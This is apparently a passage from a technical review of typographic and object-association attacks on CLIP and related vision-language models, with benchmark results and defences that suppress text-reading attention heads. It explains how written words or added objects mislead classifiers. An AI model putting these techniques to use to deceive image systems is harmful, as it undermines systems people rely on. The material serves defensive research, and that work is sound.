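where e is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. This leaves everything at right angles to e unchanged. It improved results by a factor of 1.3 on FairFace and 1.7 on celebrity photographs compared with rebuilding the vector. The same study found that choosing features by their CLIP scores failed to find the relevant ones, so a feature's apparent subject is not enough to decide what to remove.

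*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) replaces the outputs of attention heads that carry a misleading attribute with their averages, and strengthens the parts of other heads' outputs that help identify the correct class. This can correct a shortcut such as using gender to guess hair colour, but someone has to identify the shortcut first.

Retraining doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested a method for training CLIP to perform equally well across groups. On FairFace, a version trained to balance both age and race did no better across age groups than versions that ignored age, and sometimes did worse.

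After any of these changes, an auditor should repeat the measurements on the whole vector and the finished system, using words and photographs that were not used to choose what to remove. They should also check that the system still performs its legitimate tasks. Removing the neuron for hate speech, for example, could make a content filter less effective.

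## Measuring how words and associated images mislead the model

CLIP's associations can distort its answers unintentionally, but people can also exploit them. The simplest way is to put a misleading word in the picture, which Goh and colleagues called a typographic attack. They stuck handwritten labels on common objects, including the word "iPod" on an apple, and had CLIP classify photographs of them. The labels often changed CLIP's answer to the written word.

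The label reaches the image encoder as pixels, just as the apple does. If CLIP has learned to connect the written word with pictures of iPods, the label moves the image's vector towards captions about iPods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a plain apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 to "a photo of an iPod". After scaling by 100, the apple caption is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the iPod caption. If the label lowers the first similarity by only 0.02, to 0.26, and raises the second to 0.30, the iPod caption becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the apple caption and gets 98% of the probability, even though the apple is still visible.

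Researchers already knew other ways to mislead image classifiers with physical objects. An adversarial patch, for example, is a sticker with a computed pattern that can make a network classify almost anything as a toaster. A typographic attack requires no computation or access to the model's internals. OpenAI pointed out that pen and paper are enough. However, the attack works only on models that have learned to read text in images.

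### The automated test of 2021

A few labelled objects can't show how often the attack works, so Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified them with RN50-x4. They used the same font and the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions every time. An attack succeeded if it changed the most probable class from another class to the target class. Without the added text, the classifier classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

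In one example, CLIP's two most probable classes for a photograph of a chihuahua were "Chihuahua" at 17.5% and "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. With the word "pizza" written across the photograph eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

The success rates varied widely between texts:

| Target class | Added text | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
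|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Looking through neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Looking through neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Looking through neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are for linear probes, but Chelsea Voss, who ran the tests, confirmed that the attacks also worked in zero-shot classification. The probes must have used many more neurons than the sparse probe, which used three per class and was much less accurate.

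The article also gives a headline success rate of 97% for the most successful attacks, with about 7% of the pixels changed, which is higher than any of the four rates in the table. In a test of 1,000 images, the margin of error around 95.4% is about 1.3 percentage points, so 97% is probably not a second measurement of the same attack. It could come from another text or from zero-shot classification. The 95.4% figure is more useful because the text and classifier behind it are known.

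The test counted only mistakes in favour of the target class. Covering part of a photograph can cause mistakes even if the text means nothing, but with 1,000 classes, those mistakes would rarely favour the target. Even the 36.4% rate for "$$$" is therefore good evidence that the content of the text matters.

### How CLIP compares with people

Goh and colleagues compared the attack with the Stroop effect, which J. R. Stroop described in 1935. People take longer and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in blue. The researchers gave CLIP similar images and used zero-shot classification to see which colour it chose, and it had a very high error rate. They noted that CLIP, unlike people, can't slow down for the harder task.

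Another difference is that people in a Stroop experiment are told to ignore the word, while CLIP is given only a list of captions. "Green" is a reasonable caption for a picture of the word "green" in any ink, so some of CLIP's errors may come from an ambiguous task. An evaluator could test this with more specific captions, such as "a word printed in blue ink", and with meaningless strings of coloured letters.

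The same ambiguity affects typographic attacks. If someone writes "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a dog, a caption that mentions pizza is defensible, but answering "pizza" is clearly a mistake when the user wants to know which object is in the photograph.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Goh and colleagues wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. OpenAI's example was neuron 1330, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron with text. This fits the idea that the neuron causes the misclassification, but they did not report switching it off and repeating the attack. A model might also recognize a word through a combination of many neurons, none of which responds to both the word and the object.

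The neurons and the weakness could both come from the captions. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion image–text pairs. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images, including many posters, book covers, advertisements and slides. For 61% of the images with writing, the caption repeated at least one of the words. The introduction gives this share as over 90%, but the paper's counts don't support that.

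When captions repeat text that appears in the images, a model can do well in training without recognising any objects. If the caption of a book cover is the title printed on it, the model can match the two by reading the title.

To find out how much the writing affects CLIP's scores, Lin and colleagues removed it from images and filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. They then measured each image's similarity to its caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

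| Images | Average similarity to the caption |
|---|---|
| With no writing | 0.322 |
| With writing | 0.336 |
| After removing the words that the caption repeats | 0.299 |
| After removing areas shaped like the text in another image | 0.334 |

The last row is a control for the damage caused by the editing. Removing the repeated words lowered the average score by 0.035 more than this control did. When CLIP compares two captions, a difference of that size changes the odds between them by a factor of e³·⁵, or about 33. Some images scored higher without their text. For example, removing the name "EMILY" from a bag raised the image's score for a caption that described the bag.

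OpenAI's models also helped spread this kind of data. The LAION-2B filter discarded image-caption pairs that CLIP scored below 0.28 for similarity, which favours images that contain words from their captions. About 15% of the caption words in LAION-2B also appear in the picture, compared with 6% in Conceptual 12M, which was built without CLIP. The two collections differ in other ways, so the filter may explain only part of the gap.

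Lin and colleagues then trained new models on different subsets of LAION-2B. Trained on 12 million image-caption pairs, a ResNet-50 model reached 36.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with randomly chosen pairs, 40.9% when none of the images contained writing, and 12.9% when all of them did. Models trained only on images with writing were the best at matching a picture of a word with the same word as a caption.

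Writing in the training images did little harm to ImageNet accuracy when the captions didn't repeat it. In a smaller experiment with 3 million image-caption pairs, training on the random subset gave 20.4% accuracy. Training on images with writing gave 19.3% when their captions repeated none of it, but only 1.2% when the images contained every word of their captions. The repetition therefore seems to keep a model from learning about objects.

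Another model, trained on about 100 million pairs with no detected writing, had an average similarity of 0.163 between pictures of words and the same words as captions, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The filtered model's smaller training set probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs scored 0.268, even though it was much worse at recognising ImageNet's objects.

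These experiments are good evidence that the choice of training data affects how well CLIP reads. They don't show whether the models that read less well have fewer multimodal neurons, because Lin and colleagues didn't examine neurons. Lin and colleagues also didn't measure how often a misleading word changes the answer, and this can't be inferred from reading ability alone, because a model can read well and still give more weight to the object than to the word.

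The ability to read text in images also has legitimate uses. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model that connects images and text, on subsets of the same data. Training it only on images that contain writing raised its accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs from 71.1% to 68.9%.

### Whether CLIP can tell a word from an object

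Even if a neuron responds in the same way to a pizza and to the word "pizza", CLIP's vector for the image appears to preserve the difference between them. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found that the image encoder closely links written words to the matching visual concepts. According to a summary in *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025), it also found that a linear projection can separate the written features from the visual ones. A linear projection multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which can keep some directions and discard others.

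This is possible even when individual neurons respond to both. Suppose neuron A responds to pizzas and to the word "pizza", while neuron B responds only to the letters:

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pizza | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The word "pizza" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A dog with the word "pizza" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier that uses only neuron A would mistake the labelled dog for a pizza, but one that uses A − B would not. CLIP has neurons that respond mainly to spelling, which could serve as neuron B.

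So a multimodal neuron can provide a path for the attack, but whether the attack succeeds also depends on how the rest of the model uses that neuron. In zero-shot classification, the weights come from the captions. Training gives CLIP little reason to subtract the evidence that writing in an image provides, because web captions so often repeat that writing.

### Handwritten notes in photographs

The 2021 test used text added by software and covered only one CLIP model. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 models that match images with text, including CLIP and its successors, on photographs of real handwriting. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. Their 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words. The largest earlier collection of real attacks, RTA-100, had 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects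 and 100 words.

The researchers made two edited versions of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, which shows how well the model does without the word. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard computer font. For every image, the model chose between the name of the object and the written word.

Almost all the models recognised the objects when the notes were blank. Handwriting lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and computer text lowered it by 36. The accuracy of RN50-x4, the model with the Spider-Man neuron, fell from 98.2% to 32.9% with handwriting and 26.4% with computer text. With only two labels to choose from, accuracy below 50% means the model chose the label matching the writing more often than the one matching the object.

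These results are not directly comparable with those from 2021. The earlier attacks used eight copies of the text, and the target had to score higher than every other ImageNet class. In SCAM, one small note was usually enough, and the written word only had to score higher than the object's name. A user who gives CLIP a longer list of labels may not include the word on the note, in which case CLIP can't choose it.

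The average also includes 13 models trained on relatively small datasets. They were right only about 73% to 91% of the time with blank notes, and the writing barely changed their accuracy, probably because they had not learned to read well enough. Without these models, the average drop from handwriting would be about 30 points.

Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that computer text is a reliable substitute for handwriting in tests. This is largely true for the models that were at least 90% accurate with blank notes. On average, handwriting misled these models on 359 images, and computer text misled them on 341 of the same images. But computer text also misled them on another 154, so a test that uses it will tend to overstate the risk from handwriting.

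### Which models writing misleads most

OpenAI's own models were among the most vulnerable, regardless of size. Across all 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and accuracy with handwriting. Training data made a larger difference, as these results for one encoder design, ViT-B/16, show:

| Training data | Accuracy with handwriting |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, large, filtered by words in the captions | 91.8% |
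| CommonPool, large, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, large, filtered by CLIP's scores | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| OpenAI's private data | 39.7% |

The first three rows come from the same pool of web images. Filtering it by caption words did not lower accuracy, but filtering it with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. This fits the findings of Lin and colleagues, since a CLIP model that gives high scores to repeated text would keep more of it. The filter may also have produced a generally more capable model, and results from the 13 models trained on little data suggest that less capable models are harder to mislead with words.

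The two studies disagree about how strongly text affects the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it gave pictures of words higher similarities to the matching captions than OpenAI's version did (0.368 against 0.317), so they concluded that it was more biased towards text. Yet in SCAM, handwriting misled it less often, and its accuracy was 74.7%, against 60.8% for OpenAI's version. Similarities from different models may not be on the same scale. More importantly, a model's answer depends on whether the image matches the word's label more closely than the object's, which a picture containing only a word can't show. Someone choosing a model should therefore measure both how well it reads and how often words change its answers.

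The evidence about encoder design is weaker. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% accuracy with handwriting, and its convolutional networks averaged 35.8%. Most of that difference comes from one transformer, ViT-B/32, which scored 60.8%. The other three averaged 37.9%, about two points above the convolutional networks. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into larger patches, which may make small letters harder to read. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, smaller patches also generally went with lower accuracy, although the largest model did better than its small patches would suggest.

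SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, seems less vulnerable. On one shared dataset, two SigLIP models averaged 75.8% accuracy and two CLIP models averaged 69.0%. Nearly all of the gap was between the larger SigLIP model and the larger CLIP model, so this comparison is weak evidence about SigLIP in general. Larger sticky notes lowered accuracy across the models, so test results also depend on the size of the writing.

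### When a language model uses the image encoder

The weakness can carry over to language models that process images with CLIP. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA 1.6, all with the same OpenAI encoder. On its own, the encoder was right on 33.9% of the photographs with handwriting. The two smaller LLaVA models scored about 58%, and the largest scored 84.9%. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from 2024, scored 96.8%. A good language model can apparently make up for some of the encoder's mistakes.

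Choosing a less vulnerable encoder may not be enough. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that scored 74.8% on its own. With handwriting, this version was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the original. It was also less accurate with blank notes, so the writing caused similar drops in both, of 44 and 42 points. This was one small language model without any tuning for the new encoder, but it shows why testing the encoder can't replace testing the finished system.

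Newer work measures more than a choice between two labels. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still confuses CLIP encoders. It also uses RIO-Bench to test how well several recent language models answer questions about images that contain misleading text.

### Misleading pictures without words

An unrelated object in a picture might mislead CLIP much as written words do, if the object shares a neuron with the wrong answer. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this using their descriptions of the neurons' second-order effects, which are the neurons' contributions to the answer through later attention heads. In their illustration, CLIP associates elephants with dogs, so adding an elephant to a picture of a cat could make CLIP choose "dog".

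The researchers tested five pairs of classes on CLIP ViT-B/32. For each pair, they found subjects that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong class. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes with those subjects and an object of the correct class, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. They made 100 pictures for each pair and repeated the experiment three times. They removed pictures that showed the wrong class or didn't show the correct one.

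There were three controls. One used random neurons in place of the selected ones. Another used descriptions based on the neurons' indirect effects, meaning their total effects along every path. The third ignored neurons and used the words whose caption vectors best matched the difference between the two classes. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that misled CLIP:

| Correct class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
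|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order descriptions misled CLIP most often for every pair, with about 10 pictures in 100 on average, compared with 2 for the similar words and fewer than 1 for random neurons. The control with similar words is the most informative, because it tests whether the neurons reveal anything that the text encoder doesn't. They seem to, but the result for birds and frogs is uncertain, because the standard deviations over the three runs (4.5 for the second-order descriptions and 2.9 for the similar words) are more than enough to account for the difference.

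The researchers also mapped which parts of each picture contributed to the wrong answer. In the examples they published, the added objects contributed most and the object of the correct class contributed least. This supports their explanation that the associated objects caused the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the objects acted through the selected neurons. Proving that would require removing those neurons and classifying the same pictures again.

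The test made mistakes easier by limiting CLIP to the two classes. If a picture shows a cat and an elephant and the choices are "cat" and "dog", CLIP can't pick "elephant", but with a longer list of labels it might identify the added object correctly. The hand filtering may also have introduced bias, since people who know which method produced a picture may judge it differently.

Even under these conditions, about 90% of the pictures did not mislead CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that other neurons may partly explain this, because a neuron that supports the correct class can counteract one that supports the wrong class. The language model and image generator can also fail to include the intended objects.

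### Did knowing the neurons help the attacker?

Knowledge of the neurons helped less with written-word attacks than the 2021 article might suggest. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, thought of these attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. Anyone who notices this can try the attack by writing the name of the wrong object on a piece of paper. The words in SCAM weren't based on neurons, but they misled RN50-x4 about two-thirds of the time.

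Goh and colleagues found their most successful text in the table, "trash", by studying neurons. One neuron that responds to waste containers and necklaces also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". But "trash" is an obvious word to try for a waste container, even without studying neurons. The less obvious texts they found from neurons, "meow" and "$$$", worked less often than "shark", which they found by searching through ImageNet's class names. That search also found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library".

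The comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods, because each text had a different target, and some classes may be easier to imitate than others. Goh and colleagues also looked for short class names that worked well, so the names they found don't represent all class names. A better test would use the same target classes for both methods and allow each the same number of attempts.

The case for using neurons is stronger when the misleading picture contains no words. When Gandelsman and colleagues gave each method the same number of pictures, their neuron descriptions did several times better than the other methods. But an attacker who only wants a wrong answer would do better to write a misleading word by hand, at least against a model like RN50-x4. Neurons are more useful to an evaluator, who can use them to find associations, such as the one between "$$$" and piggy banks, that a test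 based on class names would miss.

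## Finding the parts that read text and suppressing them

When CLIP uses a vision transformer, its answer comes from the class token, which receives information about the picture only through attention heads. A misleading word in the picture can therefore change the answer only if some heads pass information about it to the class token. If only a few heads do this, removing them could protect CLIP from typographic attacks with little harm to its object recognition.

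### Where written words reach the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tested this idea on five OpenCLIP vision transformers of different sizes. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random position on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token's activations, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word.

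The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the final layer in every model. The probe can therefore almost always identify the word in the image from the class token's final state, even when the word doesn't change CLIP's answer.

Attention generally raised the accuracy of both probes, while the neurons after it in each layer tended to lower accuracy. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the neurons compress or discard information. But a linear probe can miss information that neurons have only converted into another form, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the neurons ignore the words.

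### Choosing which heads to remove

To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each one a typographic attention score:

T = average over images of (attention on text patches / attention on all patches)

Attention here is the weight the class token gives to each position. The score leaves out the weight the class token gives to itself. For example, if a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on patches with text and 0.2 on other patches, its score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

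Hufe and colleagues calculated the scores on 10,000 photographs with words added to the bottom two rows of patches. In ViT-B, those rows make up one seventh of the image, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14. The few heads that scored more than two standard deviations above the average were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after these heads.

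A high score doesn't prove that a head causes mistakes, so Dyslexify also tests the effect of removing it:

1. Rank the heads by score and start with the highest.
2. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, leaving the patches unchanged, and measure accuracy on images with and without added words.
3. Skip the head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on images with added words.
4. Otherwise, keep it removed and try the next head. Stop when a removal would bring the total loss on ordinary images to one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row.

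The table shows accuracy before and after this procedure. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test in which CLIP chooses from a short list the word that appears in an image.

| Model | Heads removed | ImageNet-100 with added words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
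| ViT-H | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points on ImageNet-100 images with added words, and no model lost as much as one point on the ordinary versions. Because the researchers chose the heads using ImageNet-100, other datasets are a better test of both the gains and the losses. On RTA-100's photographs of real written notes, accuracy rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points. On ordinary images from other datasets, ViT-L lost 1.74 points at telling aircraft apart and 1.17 at recognising food.

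Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that blurs any detected writing before the image reaches CLIP. It beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points on images with added words.

### Turning the heads up and down

Removing a head is an all-or-nothing test. Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the chosen heads could take from the patches. They set each head's attention on the class token to a value α and multiplied its attention on every patch by

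(1 − α) / (total attention on patches)

so that the weights still added up to 1. In the earlier example, raising the class token's attention from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for the patches. The attention on text falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.06. The score is still 0.6, because text keeps the same share of the patches' attention, but the head now brings in much less from the text.

Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is good evidence that these heads help cause the mistakes. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the effect, but the formula and the reported results match the direction given here.

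CLIP itself seems to use the same control. In ViT-B, the head with the highest score generally attended more to image patches when an image contained added words. Ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell into two groups, and those in the group whose patches received more attention often had watermarks or copyright notices. When an image contains no text, the head seems to direct its attention to the class token.

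### A medical test

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the chosen heads brought it back to 81.4%. On the dataset they had used to choose the heads, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 55.2% and recovered to 70.9%.

The method also improved accuracy on two datasets with seven or eight possible diagnoses, but only to about 25% when the images had added words. Even without added words, the model was right only about a third of the time on those datasets, so the words were not its main problem.

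### Finding the heads without labelled images

Dyslexify requires the correct class of each test image and a new accuracy measurement for every head it tries. Its score also depends only on where a head attends, although a head can attend to text without passing on much information about it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* addresses these problems with a score that includes the information the head takes from each patch.

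The method picks a direction in the head's output and calculates each position's influence on it:

influence of position j = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the attention on that position, Vⱼ measures how strongly the vector taken from it points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of these values weighted by attention. A position has a positive influence if paying more attention to it would strengthen the output in that direction. The text attribution score compares the average positive influence of text patches with that of other patches:

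score = text / (text + other)

If the same head has one text patch and one other patch, and the values V are 0 for the class token, 2 for the text and 1 for the other patch, then F = (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.8. The text's influence is 0.3 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.36, and the other patch's is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, so the score is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If the values were instead 0 for the text and 2 for the other patch, the score would be zero, although Dyslexify's attention score would be 0.6 in both cases.

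The method draws 16 random directions for each dimension of the head's output. In theory, enough random draws will probably include one that isolates the concept of text. If each draw had a 1% chance of doing so, 299 draws would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

This argument doesn't fully explain why the method works, because a head's score is an average over all the directions, and one direction that happens to match a concept would hardly change it. For random directions, a patch's expected positive influence is proportional to its attention multiplied by the distance between its vector and the head's output. The method therefore probably finds heads that attend to text patches and produce distinctive vectors for them, whether or not any direction matches a concept.

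The method examines only the last 20% of layers, using 1,280 images with words added in the margins. By default, it selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, then moves all their attention to the class token (α = 1). Finding the heads takes less than a minute per model. On ViT-H/14, the default threshold selected 15 heads and gave 76.3% accuracy on RTA-100. A looser threshold selected 24 heads and gave 75.9%, while a stricter one selected 4 and gave 66.5%.

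### A separate dictionary for each head

The same research group also tried learning the directions. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder in which each learned feature depends on only one head, and the features together predict the output of the whole attention layer.

A second measure based on these features, the clarity score, is the average similarity, measured by CLIP, between the images that most activate a feature. Images that activate a duck feature look alike, so its clarity is high. A text feature may respond to product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little in common except writing, so its clarity is low. Liu and colleagues select heads whose average clarity is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. This requires neither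 class labels nor added words.

The clarity score can be misleading if it relies on CLIP to judge image similarity, because CLIP has the same sensitivity to text that the score is meant to find. When the researchers added words from a set of five to the scoring images, CLIP judged images with the same word to be similar, and text features began to look clear. For ViT-H/14, the ranking of heads then had no correlation with their measured effects. Judging similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, avoided this problem.

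To check that the choice of heads mattered, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of the same size in each model. On average, this changed accuracy on images with added words by −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.9 to 11.6 points. In a similar test, suppressing heads chosen by clarity raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. In every model this gain was larger than the gain from the best random set, though by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG.

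The dictionaries matter less than the method's design suggests. For the text attribution score, an ordinary dictionary shared by all heads worked about as well as separate ones, and a calculation with no dictionary ranked the heads slightly better. Separate dictionaries had a clear advantage only for the clarity score.

Another test replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of heads by text attribution hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The selected heads therefore seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it spells a word. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a ranking almost as useful as real words, so some of its "text" heads may respond to anything near the edge of the image.

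### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

Always suppressing the selected heads also affects images without writing. Choosing heads by clarity cost ViT-bigG 3.3 points on ordinary images, although the average loss over five models was only about one point. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate that measures the length of the vector each selected head adds to the class token, and suppresses the head only if this length is unusually large:

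(length − usual average) / usual standard deviation > θ

Suppose a head's contribution has an average length of 2 on images without text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With θ = 1, the gate suppresses the head only when the length exceeds 2.5.

The gate cut ViT-bigG's loss to 0.4 points. It also reduced protection somewhat, because some images with misleading words didn't trigger it. The researchers chose θ by maximizing accuracy on half of their attacked images, so the gated version needs labels even when they use clarity to select the heads.

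### Older defences and how they compare

Earlier methods change CLIP's output, its captions or its weights instead of intervening on its heads. The linear projection in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* has two versions. Training rewards the "forget to spell" version for preserving matches between visual concepts and penalizes it for preserving matches that depend on written words. Reversing the rewards and penalties gives a "learn to spell" version. Both take little compute to train because they use saved vectors, so CLIP doesn't need to be run again.

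*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) instead trains one artificial word that goes into the caption with the class name. An extra penalty during training keeps the class names' original meanings. Placing the word at the beginning of the caption raised accuracy on real attacks from 46.8% to 63.1%, but lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 61.6% to 60.5%. Placing it at the end gave only 55.7% on real attacks.

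A third approach, PAINT, trains the whole model further on images with added words, then averages the new and old weights to limit the damage to other abilities.

Another option is to suppress learned features. Joseph and colleagues applied the method they had used for blond hair to images with added words, and also suppressed any features with similar directions. This removed about 1% of the features in ViT-B/32's last layer and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On the sticky-note photographs from the disentangling study, accuracy rose from 54% to 79%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix. Using both methods raised it to 88%. They are easy to combine because suppressing features changes the image encoder, while Defense-Prefix changes only the captions.

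The table compares the prefix with the head-based methods, averaged over five models. The last column is for images to which an image editor added writing, such as neon signs and billboards.

| Defence | What it trains | Labelled images needed | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Generated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | One artificial word | Many | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
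| Dyslexify, rerun | Nothing | Yes | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Random directions | Nothing | Few or none | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionaries, clarity | Dictionaries | None | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Dictionaries, text attribution | Dictionaries | Few | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Dictionaries, clarity with gate | Dictionaries | Some, to set θ | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The random directions did slightly better on both attack datasets than the learned dictionaries, which take much longer to train. Liu and colleagues didn't include this comparison. The rerun of Dyslexify used less data than the original, which reached 68.5% on RTA-100. The newer methods' advantage over Dyslexify is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

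Comparisons on the sticky-note photographs are less reliable because the percentages Liu and colleagues report fit a set of 160 photographs for their own method but 180 for the older ones. Which method does better can also depend on the dataset. For ViT-L, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy on these photographs from 50.6% to 82.8%, while Dyslexify reached 60.6%. On RTA-100, Dyslexify did better, reaching 71.0% compared with 62.2% for Defense-Prefix.

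Training the prefix for ViT-B took about four hours on one GPU, while Dyslexify took just over one hour. For ViT-L, both took about six and a half hours. Hufe and colleagues report that Dyslexify finds nearly the same heads with a much smaller set of images, which would cut its time considerably.

### Losing the ability to read

Dyslexify lowered accuracy at reading words by 12 to 31 points, so it is a poor choice for a system that has to read signs or labels. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss for their method, but it probably occurs there too, since they also suppress heads that respond to writing. The gate avoids unnecessary suppression on images without text, but it doesn't solve this problem because it is most likely to suppress the heads on images where the user might want CLIP to read.

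Defense-Prefix preserves the ability to read text because it doesn't change the image encoder. The same image vector can be compared with prefixed captions to identify an object and with ordinary captions to read a word. A learned projection also leaves the original vector available. If heads or features are suppressed, the system would have to run the image encoder a second time without the suppression to read text. If the encoder has been fine-tuned, the system would need a copy of the original weights.

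A word can also remain available elsewhere in the encoder. Dyslexify protects only the class token, while language models such as LLaVA use the vectors at the image patches. For language models, Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' whole output to zero. This improved Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL by at most a few points and had almost no effect on InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing random heads worked as well as zeroing the selected ones on easy and medium questions and only slightly worse on hard ones, so the localization found in CLIP doesn't clearly extend to these models.

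### Attackers who adapt

A fair test of a defence lets the attacker know about it and change tactics. An evaluator can run such a test by trying many words, fonts, sizes and positions on the defended model and keeping the ones that work, much as Goh and colleagues did when they searched through class names. Hufe and colleagues considered such a test infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written words directly, but typographic attacks have never needed gradients.

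Liu and colleagues expect their method to withstand changes of wording or font, since the selected heads respond even to scrambled letters. They say heavily distorted writing, unusual handwriting or very low contrast might get around it. The sticky-note photographs include ordinary handwriting, but the people who wrote the notes weren't trying to defeat the method. An attacker could also look for writing that influences CLIP's answer through heads the method didn't select. With the gated version, small or faint words might mislead CLIP without making any selected head active enough to trigger the gate.

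These defences also probably won't stop attacks that use no words. If an elephant in an image pushes CLIP towards "dog", the effect doesn't depend on reading, so heads that respond to writing are unlikely to cause most of it.

### What this means for concept neurons

Goh and colleagues attributed typographic attacks to neurons that respond to both an object and its name. In a vision transformer, information about the word must also move from its patches to the class token, and the experiments on heads add this step to the explanation. The experiments don't show where CLIP connects the letters with the object. Neurons at the text patches could do this before the heads act, or neurons at the class token could do it afterwards. ViT-B's highest-scoring head is near the middle of the network, so several layers of neurons come after it.

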